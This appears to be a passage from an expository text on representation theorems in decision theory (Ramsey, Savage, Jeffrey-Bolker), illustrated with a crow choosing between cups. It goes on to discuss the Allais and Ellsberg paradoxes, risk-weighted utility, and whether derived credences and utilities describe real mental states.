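The method also depends on ethical neutrality. Suppose a nut is worth 15 to the crow when the lid is red and 10 when it is blue. The crow would be indifferent between the two prospects if 15P = 10(1 − P), so its credence P that the lid is red would be 0.4. A keeper who thought the crow didn't care about the lid's colour would conclude that its credence was 0.5, and would then get the other measurements wrong too. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and develops one that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions.

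### Savage's acts and states

Savage's book, first published in 1954, derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between *acts*. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. A state is a way the world might be, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person.

In Savage's example, someone has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and destroys the other five if it is rotten. If the person also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage says we can use four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. In the model's terms, he refines the partition until each act has a definite consequence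 in every cell.

Savage prefers to find out which of two events a person considers more probable by offering a choice rather than by asking. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if he names one that turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that his interest in having good eggs doesn't affect his choice. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more probable that the brown one is good.

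The same method works for the crow, if the keeper pays the prizes himself.

| Bet | Food left (credence 0.6) | Food right (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On left | Nut (10) | Nothing (0) | 6 |
| On right | Nothing (0) | Nut (10) | 4 |

The crow prefers the bet on left, so it considers "left" more probable. An observer can draw this conclusion from the preference alone, without the credences or utilities in the table. But the conclusion follows only if the crow's preferences have the right structure, which Savage's axioms are meant to guarantee.

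One of the axioms is that the size of the prize makes no difference to which side the crow would rather bet on. If it prefers to bet on the left when the prize is a nut, it also prefers the left when the prize is insects. Savage admits that someone might change his mind when the prize goes up from a penny to a dollar, because a penny wasn't worth much thought. He deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. He considers treating calculation as another act the person must decide on, but suspects that this would lead to an endless regress.

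### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduces his best-known axiom with the example of a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage says that, except possibly for the assumption that preferences form an order, he knows of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

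He doesn't use this version as an axiom because it refers to what someone would prefer if they *knew* something, and his theory doesn't define knowledge. The formal version compares two acts that have the same consequences outside some event B. Changing those shared consequences in the same way for both acts doesn't change the preference between them.

| Act | Food left, lid red | Food left, lid blue | Food right |
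|---|---|---|---|
| f | Nut | Nothing | Nothing |
| g | Insects | Insects | Nothing |
| f′ | Nut | Nothing | Nut |
| g′ | Insects | Insects | Nut |

If the crow prefers f to g, it must also prefer f′ to g′, because the acts in each pair differ only when the food is on the left, and in the same way. If w₁ and w₂ each have credence 0.3, f is worth 3 and g is worth 1.8, while f′ is worth 7 and g′ is worth 5.8, so the difference is 1.2 in both pairs.

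This also allows probabilities to add up. Suppose the crow would rather bet on B than on C, and D can't occur together with either. By the sure-thing principle, it would rather bet on "B or D" than on "C or D", because the two bets pay the same if D occurs. As Savage puts it, offering a consolation prize in case D happens should not affect the person's guess.

### Attaching any outcome to any state

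The axioms apply to every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform and constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage uses constant acts to define preference between consequences. He then assumes that learning that an event has occurred never changes such a preference, unless the person regards the event as virtually impossible.

An example of Savage's seems to contradict this assumption. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic wasn't near water. Savage replies that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit. If we describe these consequences fully enough, their value no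 longer depends on where the picnic is.

This reply makes the first assumption harder to accept. If "a refreshing swim with friends" is a consequence, there has to be an act that produces it in every state, including those where the picnic is nowhere near water. Kim quotes a letter to the economist Robert Aumann in which Savage agreed that his theory had serious difficulties, but said he would live with them until something better came along.

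Savage has to assume that an outcome has the same value in every state, because we can infer only the product of credence and utility from bets. The following two descriptions fit the crow's bets equally well.

| Description | Credence in left | Value of nut if left | Credence in right | Value of nut if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Second | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 8 |

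On both descriptions, the bet on left is worth 6 and the bet on right is worth 4. If the second description also multiplies every other utility by 1.2 when the food is on the left and by 0.8 when it is on the right, the two agree about every act. For example, getting insects for sure is worth 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 3 on the second description, the same as on the first. Savage's axioms don't rule out the second description. His probabilities are unique only among descriptions in which each consequence has the same utility in every state, and the crow's choices alone don't show that we should prefer such a description.

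### From comparisons to numbers

We can know that the crow considers "left" more probable than "right" without knowing whether its credence in "left" is 0.6. Savage gets numbers by assuming that the states can be divided as finely as we like. More exactly, if the creature prefers one act to another, then for any consequence there is a partition of the states so fine that the preference would stay the same if either act were changed to have that consequence in any single cell. He supports this by imagining a coin tossed many times, which divides the states into one cell for each sequence of heads and tails.

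Suppose the crow considers all 16 sequences of four tosses equally probable. If its credence in "left" is 0.6, it will prefer a bet on left to a bet on any 9 of the sequences, but prefer a bet on any 10 to a bet on left. Its credence is therefore between 9/16 and 10/16, or 0.5625 and 0.625. With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences, and the same method places its credence between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses would narrow the range.

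The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. Savage's proof uses partitions that are *almost uniform*, meaning that no r cells are together more probable than any r + 1 cells. He counts how many cells it takes to match an event, divides by the total number of cells, and shows that this ratio approaches a single limit, the event's probability, as the partitions become finer.

The theorem doesn't apply to the crow example as it stands, because Savage's axioms require infinitely many states and the example has only four worlds. To apply it, we would have to add something like the results of an endless series of coin tosses.

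Once there are probabilities, an act with finitely many consequences works like one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, so we can derive utilities in the same way. Savage also assumes that the creature has at least one strict preference, because otherwise its choices would reveal nothing. A final axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. The axioms imply that there is exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Savage had deliberately avoided assuming that utilities have upper and lower limits, partly for mathematical convenience. In the 1972 edition he reports that he and Peter Fishburn later discovered, to his surprise, that the axioms imply such limits.

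Observing enough of the preference order to apply the theorem is a separate problem. Savage describes a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim, and we don't learn how he ranks the other two. Offering him a shower or a beer afterwards doesn't help, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested asking the man to rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly. A crow can't fill in a ranking, so its keeper would have to run many separate trials and assume that its preferences stayed the same between them.

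### Jeffrey and Bolker's ranking of propositions

Jeffrey's theory needs no imaginary acts. The creature ranks propositions, including propositions about what it will do, by how much it would like them to be true. The desirability of a proposition A is still an average weighted by credence, but we can take it over the cells B₁, B₂ and so on of any partition, instead of over single worlds:

d(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) × d(A and Bᵢ), where the sum is over the cells compatible with A.

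Here P(Bᵢ | A) is the creature's credence in Bᵢ conditional on A. Let A be the proposition that the crow lifts the left cup. Partitioning the worlds by where the food is gives A a desirability of 6, as before. We could also partition them by the colour of the lid. If the crow's credence in "left" is 0.6 for each colour, lifting the left cup has a desirability of 6 whether the lid is red or blue, so the average is again 6. The formula gives the same result for every partition.

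Bolker's theorem assumes that the order is complete, transitive and continuous, and that every possible proposition can be split into smaller ones without end. It also assumes two axioms based on averaging. Under one of them, when A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks strictly between them if A is better than B, and is as good as each if they are equally good. For example, "I get food or insects" ranks below "I get food" and above "I get insects".

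The other, called impartiality, provides a test of equal probability. Suppose the crow ranks two incompatible propositions A and B equally, and ranks a third proposition C, incompatible with both, below them. If the crow also ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally, then A and B must be equally probable, because otherwise the more probable one would raise the average more. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every proposition C that the creature doesn't rank equally with A and B.

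These axioms guarantee that some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities fits the preference order, but usually many do. Suppose the crow has credence 0.5 that it will leave for insects, 0.3 that it will lift the left cup and find food, and 0.2 that it will lift the left cup and find nothing. The table compares these credences with a second set of numbers for every proposition formed from the three outcomes.

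| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.30 | 10 | 0.63 | 10 |
| Food or nothing (lifts left) | 0.50 | 6 | 0.65 | 9.69 |
| Food or insects | 0.80 | 5.63 | 0.98 | 9.64 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 9.45 |
| Insects | 0.50 | 3 | 0.35 | 9 |
| Insects or nothing | 0.70 | 2.14 | 0.37 | 8.51 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

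Both sets rank the seven propositions in the same order and satisfy the averaging formula, but insects are more probable than food in the first set and less probable in the second. Insects are also more desirable in the second set, and the different probabilities offset this.

The same change works when we split the propositions further. For suitable constants a, b, c and k, we can replace P and d with

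P′(A) = P(A) × (c × d(A) + k) and d′(A) = (a × d(A) + b) / (c × d(A) + k).

In the table, a = 2.1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and k = 0.1. The expression c × d(A) + k must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for the proposition that is true in all worlds, and ak must be greater than bc to keep the preference order the same. If desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be 0, because any other value would make the expression negative for some proposition. The probabilities would then be unique. Otherwise, we need more information to determine them. Knowing that the crow considers insects more probable than food would rule out the second set in the table, but other sets would still fit. Knowing that its credence in insects is exactly 0.5 would determine the probabilities, because c would then have to be 0.

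Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid the problem by stating the chances in advance, and Savage by attaching the same consequences to different states. Jeffrey's crow can rank only propositions to which it already assigns some credence. Adding a lottery doesn't help, because the transformation also changes the probabilities of the propositions that describe the lottery.

All four theorems require a complete and transitive order. They differ in the following ways.

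| Theorem | What the creature ranks | Main further assumptions | What the theorem delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with known chances | Independence and continuity | Utilities, with a free zero and unit; the chances are given |
| Ramsey | Outcomes and bets on propositions | An ethically neutral proposition with credence 0.5; outcomes at all intermediate values | Utilities, with a free zero and unit; then credences |
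| Savage | All functions from states to consequences | The sure-thing principle; consequences worth the same in every state; endlessly divisible states | One probability function; utilities with limits and a free zero and unit |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions, including those about acts | Averaging and impartiality; endlessly divisible propositions | Pairs of probabilities and desirabilities, usually not unique |

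### Where the question comes in

Savage's states are the cells of a question, as are the column headings of any decision table. The choice of question affects how we calculate expected utility, but a finer question doesn't always change the result.

Adding the colour of the lid to the crow's question of where the food is makes no difference, because the extra columns only repeat existing entries. But if we merge "left" and "right" into a single cell, "there is food under one of the cups", lifting the left cup no longer has a constant payoff in that cell, because it is worth 10 in some worlds and 0 in others. We can still enter a single number for the cell, but it must be the average, 6, to give the correct result. Calculating this average requires the credence of 0.6 in "left", although the coarse question doesn't distinguish left from right.

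Kim gives a general rule for such cases. A consequence in a coarse description is an act in a finer one, with different consequences in different states. To keep the two descriptions consistent, the utility of the coarse consequence must be the average of the utilities of the finer consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the finer states.

In his example, Carl can spend a small inheritance on a trip to the Maldives or invest it in the hope of affording an expedition to Everest. Suppose, for illustration, that he values the Everest trip at 10, the Maldives at 4 and staying at home at 0, and gives the investment a 0.5 probability of succeeding. Investing then has an expected value of 5, which is more than the Maldives trip's 4, so he invests.

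Carl then asks whether he would reach the summit. Suppose he would reach it only in good weather, which has a probability of 0.5 however the investment turns out, and that an expedition is worth 10 to him if he reaches the summit and 2 if he doesn't. The Everest trip is now worth 6 on average, and investing is worth 3, so he should go to the Maldives. The two descriptions lead to different choices because the first valued the trip as if he were certain to reach the summit. If Carl had valued it at 6 from the start, he would have chosen the Maldives without asking about the summit.

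### Small worlds

No one could use a question so fine that every outcome was completely specific, though that would be safest. Savage contrasts the proverb "Look before you leap" with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first means choosing a single plan for the rest of your life, covering everything that might happen. Savage considers this absurd, and says we can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. In practice we apply the theory to a *small world*, a simplified description that leaves most things out. *Making decisions in large worlds* emphasises that Savage thought his theory valid only in small worlds, and argues that we need something else when it isn't feasible to look before every leap.

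The crow's four possible worlds are already small in this sense, since they leave out the weather, the time of day and almost everything else.

Savage tried to explain how a small world relates to the *grand world*, which leaves nothing out. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, so the small world is a partition of the grand one. A small world also simplifies consequences. In Savage's example, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Getting the convertible is treated as a definite outcome in the small world, but in the grand world it is an act with uncertain consequences, because the car's value depends on whether Jones gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm.

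This can distort the probabilities even when the creature's preferences in the small world satisfy every axiom. Suppose another crow sometimes waits nearby and takes half of any prize. Our crow thinks the rival is there exactly when the food is on the right, and its credence in each side is 0.5. It values half a prize half as much as a whole one.

| Bet that pays a nut | Food left, no rival | Food right, rival nearby | Expected utility |
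|---|---|---|---|
| On left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| On right | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the keeper doesn't know about the rival. His description mentions only where the food is and what prize he hands over, so "a nut" has the same utility on both sides. He sees that the crow values the bet on left twice as much as the bet on right. He applies Savage's method and concludes that the crow's credence is 2/3 for "left" and 1/3 for "right".

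Further bets of this kind wouldn't reveal the keeper's mistake. If an act gives a prize with a full value of x on the left and one with a full value of y on the right, its value to the crow is 0.5x + 0.25y. The keeper calculates (2/3)x + (1/3)y, which is always 4/3 times as much. The two descriptions therefore agree on every choice between such acts. Each has a unique probability function, but the probabilities differ.

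Kim defines a weak kind of stability, in which preferences stay the same when we describe a decision more finely, and a strong kind, in which probabilities and utilities also stay the same. The keeper's description is weakly but not strongly stable with respect to the rival. Kim says it is well known that different coherent descriptions can yield different probabilities for the same preferences, and cites Glenn Shafer's work on Savage.

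The error is harmless if the keeper only wants to predict which of these bets the crow will take, but it matters if he uses 2/3 as the crow's credence in other decisions. Suppose he offers a prize that the rival can't take, such as grain that the crow eats inside a closed box. The crow will be indifferent between betting on the left and on the right for this prize, but the keeper will predict that it prefers the left. So a wider range of choices can expose the mistake, as long as the keeper thinks to include choices like this one.

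He could also fix the problem by describing the consequences more fully, as "a whole nut" and "half a nut". But he would then need to know how the crow would rank an act that gives it a whole nut while the rival is nearby, even if such an act were impossible. Savage couldn't give general rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

Kim argues that the difficulty goes deeper, because any description simple enough for a person to understand will leave out something that could change their credences or values. Carl might become more pessimistic about his investment when he thinks about the stock market, and less keen on Everest when he thinks about frostbite. These examples show that considering a finer question can change our attitudes, but not that it always will. Someone who had already allowed for a fall in the market would have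 no reason to change their credence when they considered it explicitly. Coherence requires Carl's credence that the investment succeeds to equal his credence that the market rises and the investment succeeds, plus his credence that the market doesn't rise and the investment succeeds. But as Kim notes, if these don't add up, coherence doesn't determine which of them Carl should change.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, makes a more modest claim for expected-utility analysis. He treats it as an argument by analogy, which compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. He finds the comparison convincing for some decisions but thinks a different kind of argument is better for others.

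## What it means to act as if maximising expected utility

Suppose an observer finds that the crow's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, and works out the credences and utilities that fit them. It is tempting to conclude that these numbers describe what the crow believes and how much it wants things. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The crow's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. Any preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation, with one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit).
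3. A creature with such a representation has those credences and utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguish two uses of this argument. Some philosophers use it to explain what credences and utilities are, and others to show that a rational creature ought to have credences that obey the laws of probability and to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think it fails at both. The theorems prove that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but experiments cast doubt on whether real preferences satisfy them, and it takes a further argument to show that a creature who can be represented this way actually has those credences and utilities.

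### Choices that break the axioms

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s, using prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people to make two hypothetical choices, first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family's net income was about 3,000 pounds a month. We can picture each lottery as a draw from 100 tickets.

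| Lottery | 33 tickets | 1 ticket | 66 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

In the first choice, 82 per cent of subjects took B, which pays 2,400 for certain. In the second, 83 per cent took C. Most subjects, 61 per cent, took both B and C.

Preferring B to A and C to D violates the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same as each other on the last 66 tickets, and so do C and D. On the other 34 tickets, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. Someone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring B to A requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and preferring C to D requires the opposite. No utilities for the three sums fit both choices, so ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the pattern.

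Another pair of questions tested the independence axiom more directly. Of 95 people, 80 per cent preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. The second question only divides the chances of winning in the first by four, so under the independence axiom the preference should stay the same.

These results have held up fairly well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, although some effects were weaker. However, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, compared 81 experiments from 29 studies and found that Allais's pattern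 depends heavily on the experiment's design. It is likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. In some other designs, the opposite pattern is more common, but it also violates the sure-thing principle.

Savage made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem. He then wrote the lotteries out as numbered tickets, decided he had made a mistake, and changed one of his preferences. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave students written arguments for and against the principle, but most of those who had violated it continued to do so.

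In Daniel Ellsberg's example, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you choose between bets that pay $100.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
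| On black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that they considered red more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite. So their choices don't reveal a probability function.

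Ellsberg reported these preferences informally and gave no percentages. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets (2015), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, surveyed later experiments and found that a little over half of the subjects, on average, avoided the unknown chances. Researchers using other methods have found a weaker effect. Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the chance of red at which each subject would be indifferent between bets with known and unknown chances. To their surprise, they got the best prediction by assuming that people treat black and yellow as equally likely, with ambiguity aversion only a secondary influence.

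People also violate the axiom of order. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on *preference reversals*. People offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one often choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. If we take the prices as evidence of preference, these people's preferences form a cycle.

A defender of expected utility could claim only that people's preferences approximately satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that almost any theory is approximately true if the standard for approximation is loose enough. An approximation is interesting only if no equally simple theory fits better, and they think several equally simple theories do, including Kahneman and Tversky's later versions of prospect theory. They acknowledge that some economists disagree.

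### Redescribing the outcomes

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives a reply that saves the axioms by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who chooses lottery A and draws the losing ticket may bitterly regret giving up a certain 2,400 pounds, whereas someone who loses with C never had a certain gain to give up. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, then A and C no longer match on the first 34 tickets, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

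For example, suppose a person's utilities equal the sums in pounds, and "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −1,000. Lottery A has an expected utility of 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399, slightly less than B's certain 2,400. C is worth 825 and D is worth 816. The person takes B and C, and so maximises expected utility both times.

This explanation is natural, and some people who choose B would probably give it themselves, but it creates a technical problem. Savage's constant acts would now include one that gives the person "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain gain" whichever ticket she drew. We can hardly imagine such an act, so it is hard to know how to rank it.

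Broome limits redescription in much the same way as *Money-Pump Arguments*. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Regret arguably passes this test, because it is unpleasant. But two people who disagree about whether regret is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another will disagree about whether Allais's choices break the axioms.

### Changing the rule

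Lara Buchak's reply, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is to keep the ordinary description of the outcomes and accept that the choices violate expected utility. She argues that they can still be rational. A person may reasonably care about how an act's possible results are spread out, including how bad the worst result is, as well as about their average. Her theory adds a *risk function*, r, which determines how much a chance of doing better counts. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general formula. When an act has only two outcomes, its value is

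u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. With more outcomes, we start from the worst and add each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this gives the ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, possible gains above the minimum count for less, and the person avoids risk.

Suppose r(p) = (p + p²)/2, and utilities again equal the sums in pounds. Lottery A has a minimum of 0, a 0.99 chance of at least 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of another 100. Since r(0.99) is about 0.985 and r(0.33) is about 0.219, A is worth about 0.985 × 2,400 + 0.219 × 100 = 2,386.

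| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,409 | 2,386 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 825 | 549 |
| D | 816 | 547 |

This person takes B and C without regret. The same function also fits the other pair of questions. It values a 0.8 chance of 4,000 at 2,880, less than a certain 3,000, and a 0.2 chance of 4,000 at 480, more than the 469 for a 0.25 chance of 3,000.

Risk-weighting does not explain Ellsberg's choices. All his bets have the same two prizes, so a person with a probability function and an increasing risk function would still prefer the bet more likely to win. We can fit his results by letting degrees of belief break the laws of probability. In a theory by the economist David Schmeidler, an event never gets a lower number than any event it contains, but the numbers for two mutually exclusive events need not sum to the number for "one or the other".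 We could give red 1/3, black and yellow 1/4 each, "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 7/12. A bet on red then beats a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" beats one on "red or yellow".

The choice between Broome's reply and Buchak's also affects what we would say about the crow. Suppose the crow follows the risk-weighted rule with the function above, and values food at 10, insects at 3 and nothing at 0. It will be indifferent between the insects and a chance of about 0.42 of getting food, because r(0.42) is about 0.3. An observer who assumes that the crow maximises expected utility will therefore give the insects a utility of about 4.2 instead of 3. The observer will then wrongly predict that the crow is indifferent between "a 0.5 chance of food, otherwise insects" and a 0.71 chance of food. The crow prefers the 0.71 chance of food, because it values the first option at 3 +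 0.375 × 7, or about 5.6, and the second at about 6.1.

### One preference order, several descriptions

Even when preferences satisfy every axiom, the probability function is unique only if we fix the rule for combining beliefs and utilities. Savage's theorem assumes the expected-utility rule. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that a different belief function fits the same preferences if we also change the rule.

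Zynda's example multiplies every probability by 9 and adds 1, giving a scale from 1 to 10. The crow's credences of 0.6 in "left" and 0.4 in "right" become 6.4 and 4.6. These numbers don't obey the laws of probability, because the values for "left" and "right" add up to 11, while the value for "left or right" is 10. To compensate, the new rule multiplies each cell's utility by its belief value, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results.

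| Option | Food left (belief 6.4) | Food right (belief 4.6) | Total | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift left | 64 − 10 = 54 | 0 | 54 | 6 |
| Lift right | 0 | 46 − 10 = 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Leave for insects | 19.2 − 3 = 16.2 | 13.8 − 3 = 10.8 | 27 | 3 |

For any act, the total is exactly nine times the expected utility, so ranking acts by either gives the same order. So the crow's preferences alone can't show that its beliefs obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek asks why we should privilege the probabilistic description when a rival fits just as well.

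One answer is that Zynda's description and Savage's represent the same thing on different scales. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares Zynda's to an unusual way of measuring length. If we put rods of two and three metres end to end, we normally add their lengths to get five. We could instead give a rod of m metres the number 10ᵐ, so that these rods get 100 and 1,000, and multiply the numbers to get 100,000, which stands for five metres. The rods would be unchanged, and we could rewrite any law of physics that involves length to suit the new scale. In the same way, 0.6 with Savage's rule and 6.4 with Zynda's may be two ways of describing the same state of the crow.

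Other alternatives are harder to dismiss as notation. Suppose the crow's degrees of belief are 0.36 in "left" and 0.16 in "right", and its risk function is the square root, which turns them into 0.6 and 0.4. The crow then chooses exactly as before. But on the usual reading of the risk function, its beliefs are much weaker, and it has an attraction to risk that happens to make up for this. If its attitude to risk changed while its beliefs stayed the same, its choices would change. The draft treats this as a different psychology, as it does descriptions in which a nut's value depends on where the food is. On this view, we can know that two descriptions fit the same choices and still wonder which is true of the crow.

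So the uniqueness in the second premise is weaker than it looks. If we assume that the crow combines its beliefs and utilities by Savage's rule, we can infer its credences from its preferences. But that is an assumption about what goes on inside the crow, and the theorem doesn't support it.

### From a representation to a mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if we had settled the form of the rule, we would have no reason to think the crow has the credences and utilities in the representation. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller who never tires, but it isn't one. Similarly, a crow that simply went to the stronger smell of food might make the same choices as one that compared expected utilities.

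They illustrate the point with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but somehow leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now very confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he places a high value on endangering her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, a representation theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities, which no longer match his state of mind.

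We might object that this couldn't happen, since wanting something partly consists in being disposed to pursue it. Meacham and Weisberg allow this objection but say it adds a claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which seems right. The example shows that the theorem must be supplemented with a theory of the mind, though it doesn't show that such a mind is possible.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all possible outcomes, so every probability function fits his preferences equally well. Yet he could surely be more confident that it will rain than that it will snow. Savage excludes the monk by assuming at least one strict preference, but this doesn't explain what the monk's credences are. Eriksson and Hájek suggest that we shouldn't try to define credence in terms of anything else.

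Beliefs also affect more than preferences. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. Judging only by their choices, we might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous. Beliefs are also connected to memory, perception and emotion, and it isn't clear why their connection to preference should define them.

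If premise 3 is an empirical claim, it needs evidence from psychology, and Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. One could weaken it to claim only that people would have the credences in the representation if their preferences satisfied the axioms. But people might come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and we have never studied anyone who does. Meacham and Weisberg compare the weaker claim to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which nobody has evidence for or against.

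Alternatively, we could make the premise true by defining "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. This would be precise, but people who choose as Allais's subjects did would then have no credences or utilities. Meacham and Weisberg also object that the definition would make advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because anyone with credences and utilities in this sense is already following it.

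Easwaran adds, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), that the theorems do not indicate that a probability function built from preferences must match a person's degrees of belief. James Joyce argues instead that beliefs should obey the laws of probability because the aim is to have beliefs that are close to the truth. His argument doesn't mention preferences, so it needs a further link to action.

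None of this shows that credences and utilities aren't real. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat them as refinements of our everyday notions of confidence and desire, and to leave psychologists to find out how well the refinements work. On this approach, a representation theorem can still help us measure a creature's credences, but only once we have some other reason to think that the creature has them and combines them in the assumed way.

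### Utility as a summary of choice or as a cause of it

Many economists would reject the third premise's distinction between a representation and a mind, because they think utilities only describe preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this view the behaviouristic interpretation. Philosophers usually adopt the mentalistic interpretation, on which credences and utilities are psychologically real.

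A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes a strict version of the first view, on which choice reveals preference, with no gap between the two. On this view, saying that food has a utility of 10 and insects 3 is a compact way to describe which lotteries the crow would choose. Zynda's description is another, and we can use whichever is more convenient. But the utilities can't explain why the crow lifts the left cup, because they only summarise a pattern of choices that includes that one.

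The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of this view in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two of its claims. One is that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory. The other is that a theory's content consists only of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications about choices are the same theory.

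Dietrich and List reject both. They see no reason to fix in advance what counts as evidence, since scientists often find ways to observe things they couldn't before. What people say, and how their bodies react, might also be evidence of what they want. A keeper could measure how long the crow hesitates or how hard it searches under an empty cup. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about something other than choices. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them. We can't directly observe electrons, but we accept that they exist because our best theories depend on them.

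This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unobserved states can't be real, but it doesn't show that utilities in particular are like electrons. Showing that would require a theory that treats utilities as real and explains behaviour better than its rivals, and the experiments on Allais's and Ellsberg's choices count against the simplest such theory. Dietrich and List's mentalism also doesn't require anyone to find a utility in the brain. They reject attempts to replace beliefs and desires with brain processes, because they think psychology describes people at a different level.

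In *Rational Causes*, Grüne defends the idea that preferences help cause behaviour. He imagines Hans, who usually visits his grandmother in the hope of inheriting her money. Once, to his own surprise, Hans visited only because he was fond of her. Today he visits again. Either motive would make sense of this visit, but perhaps only one moved him, and explaining what he did requires knowing which motive had an effect.

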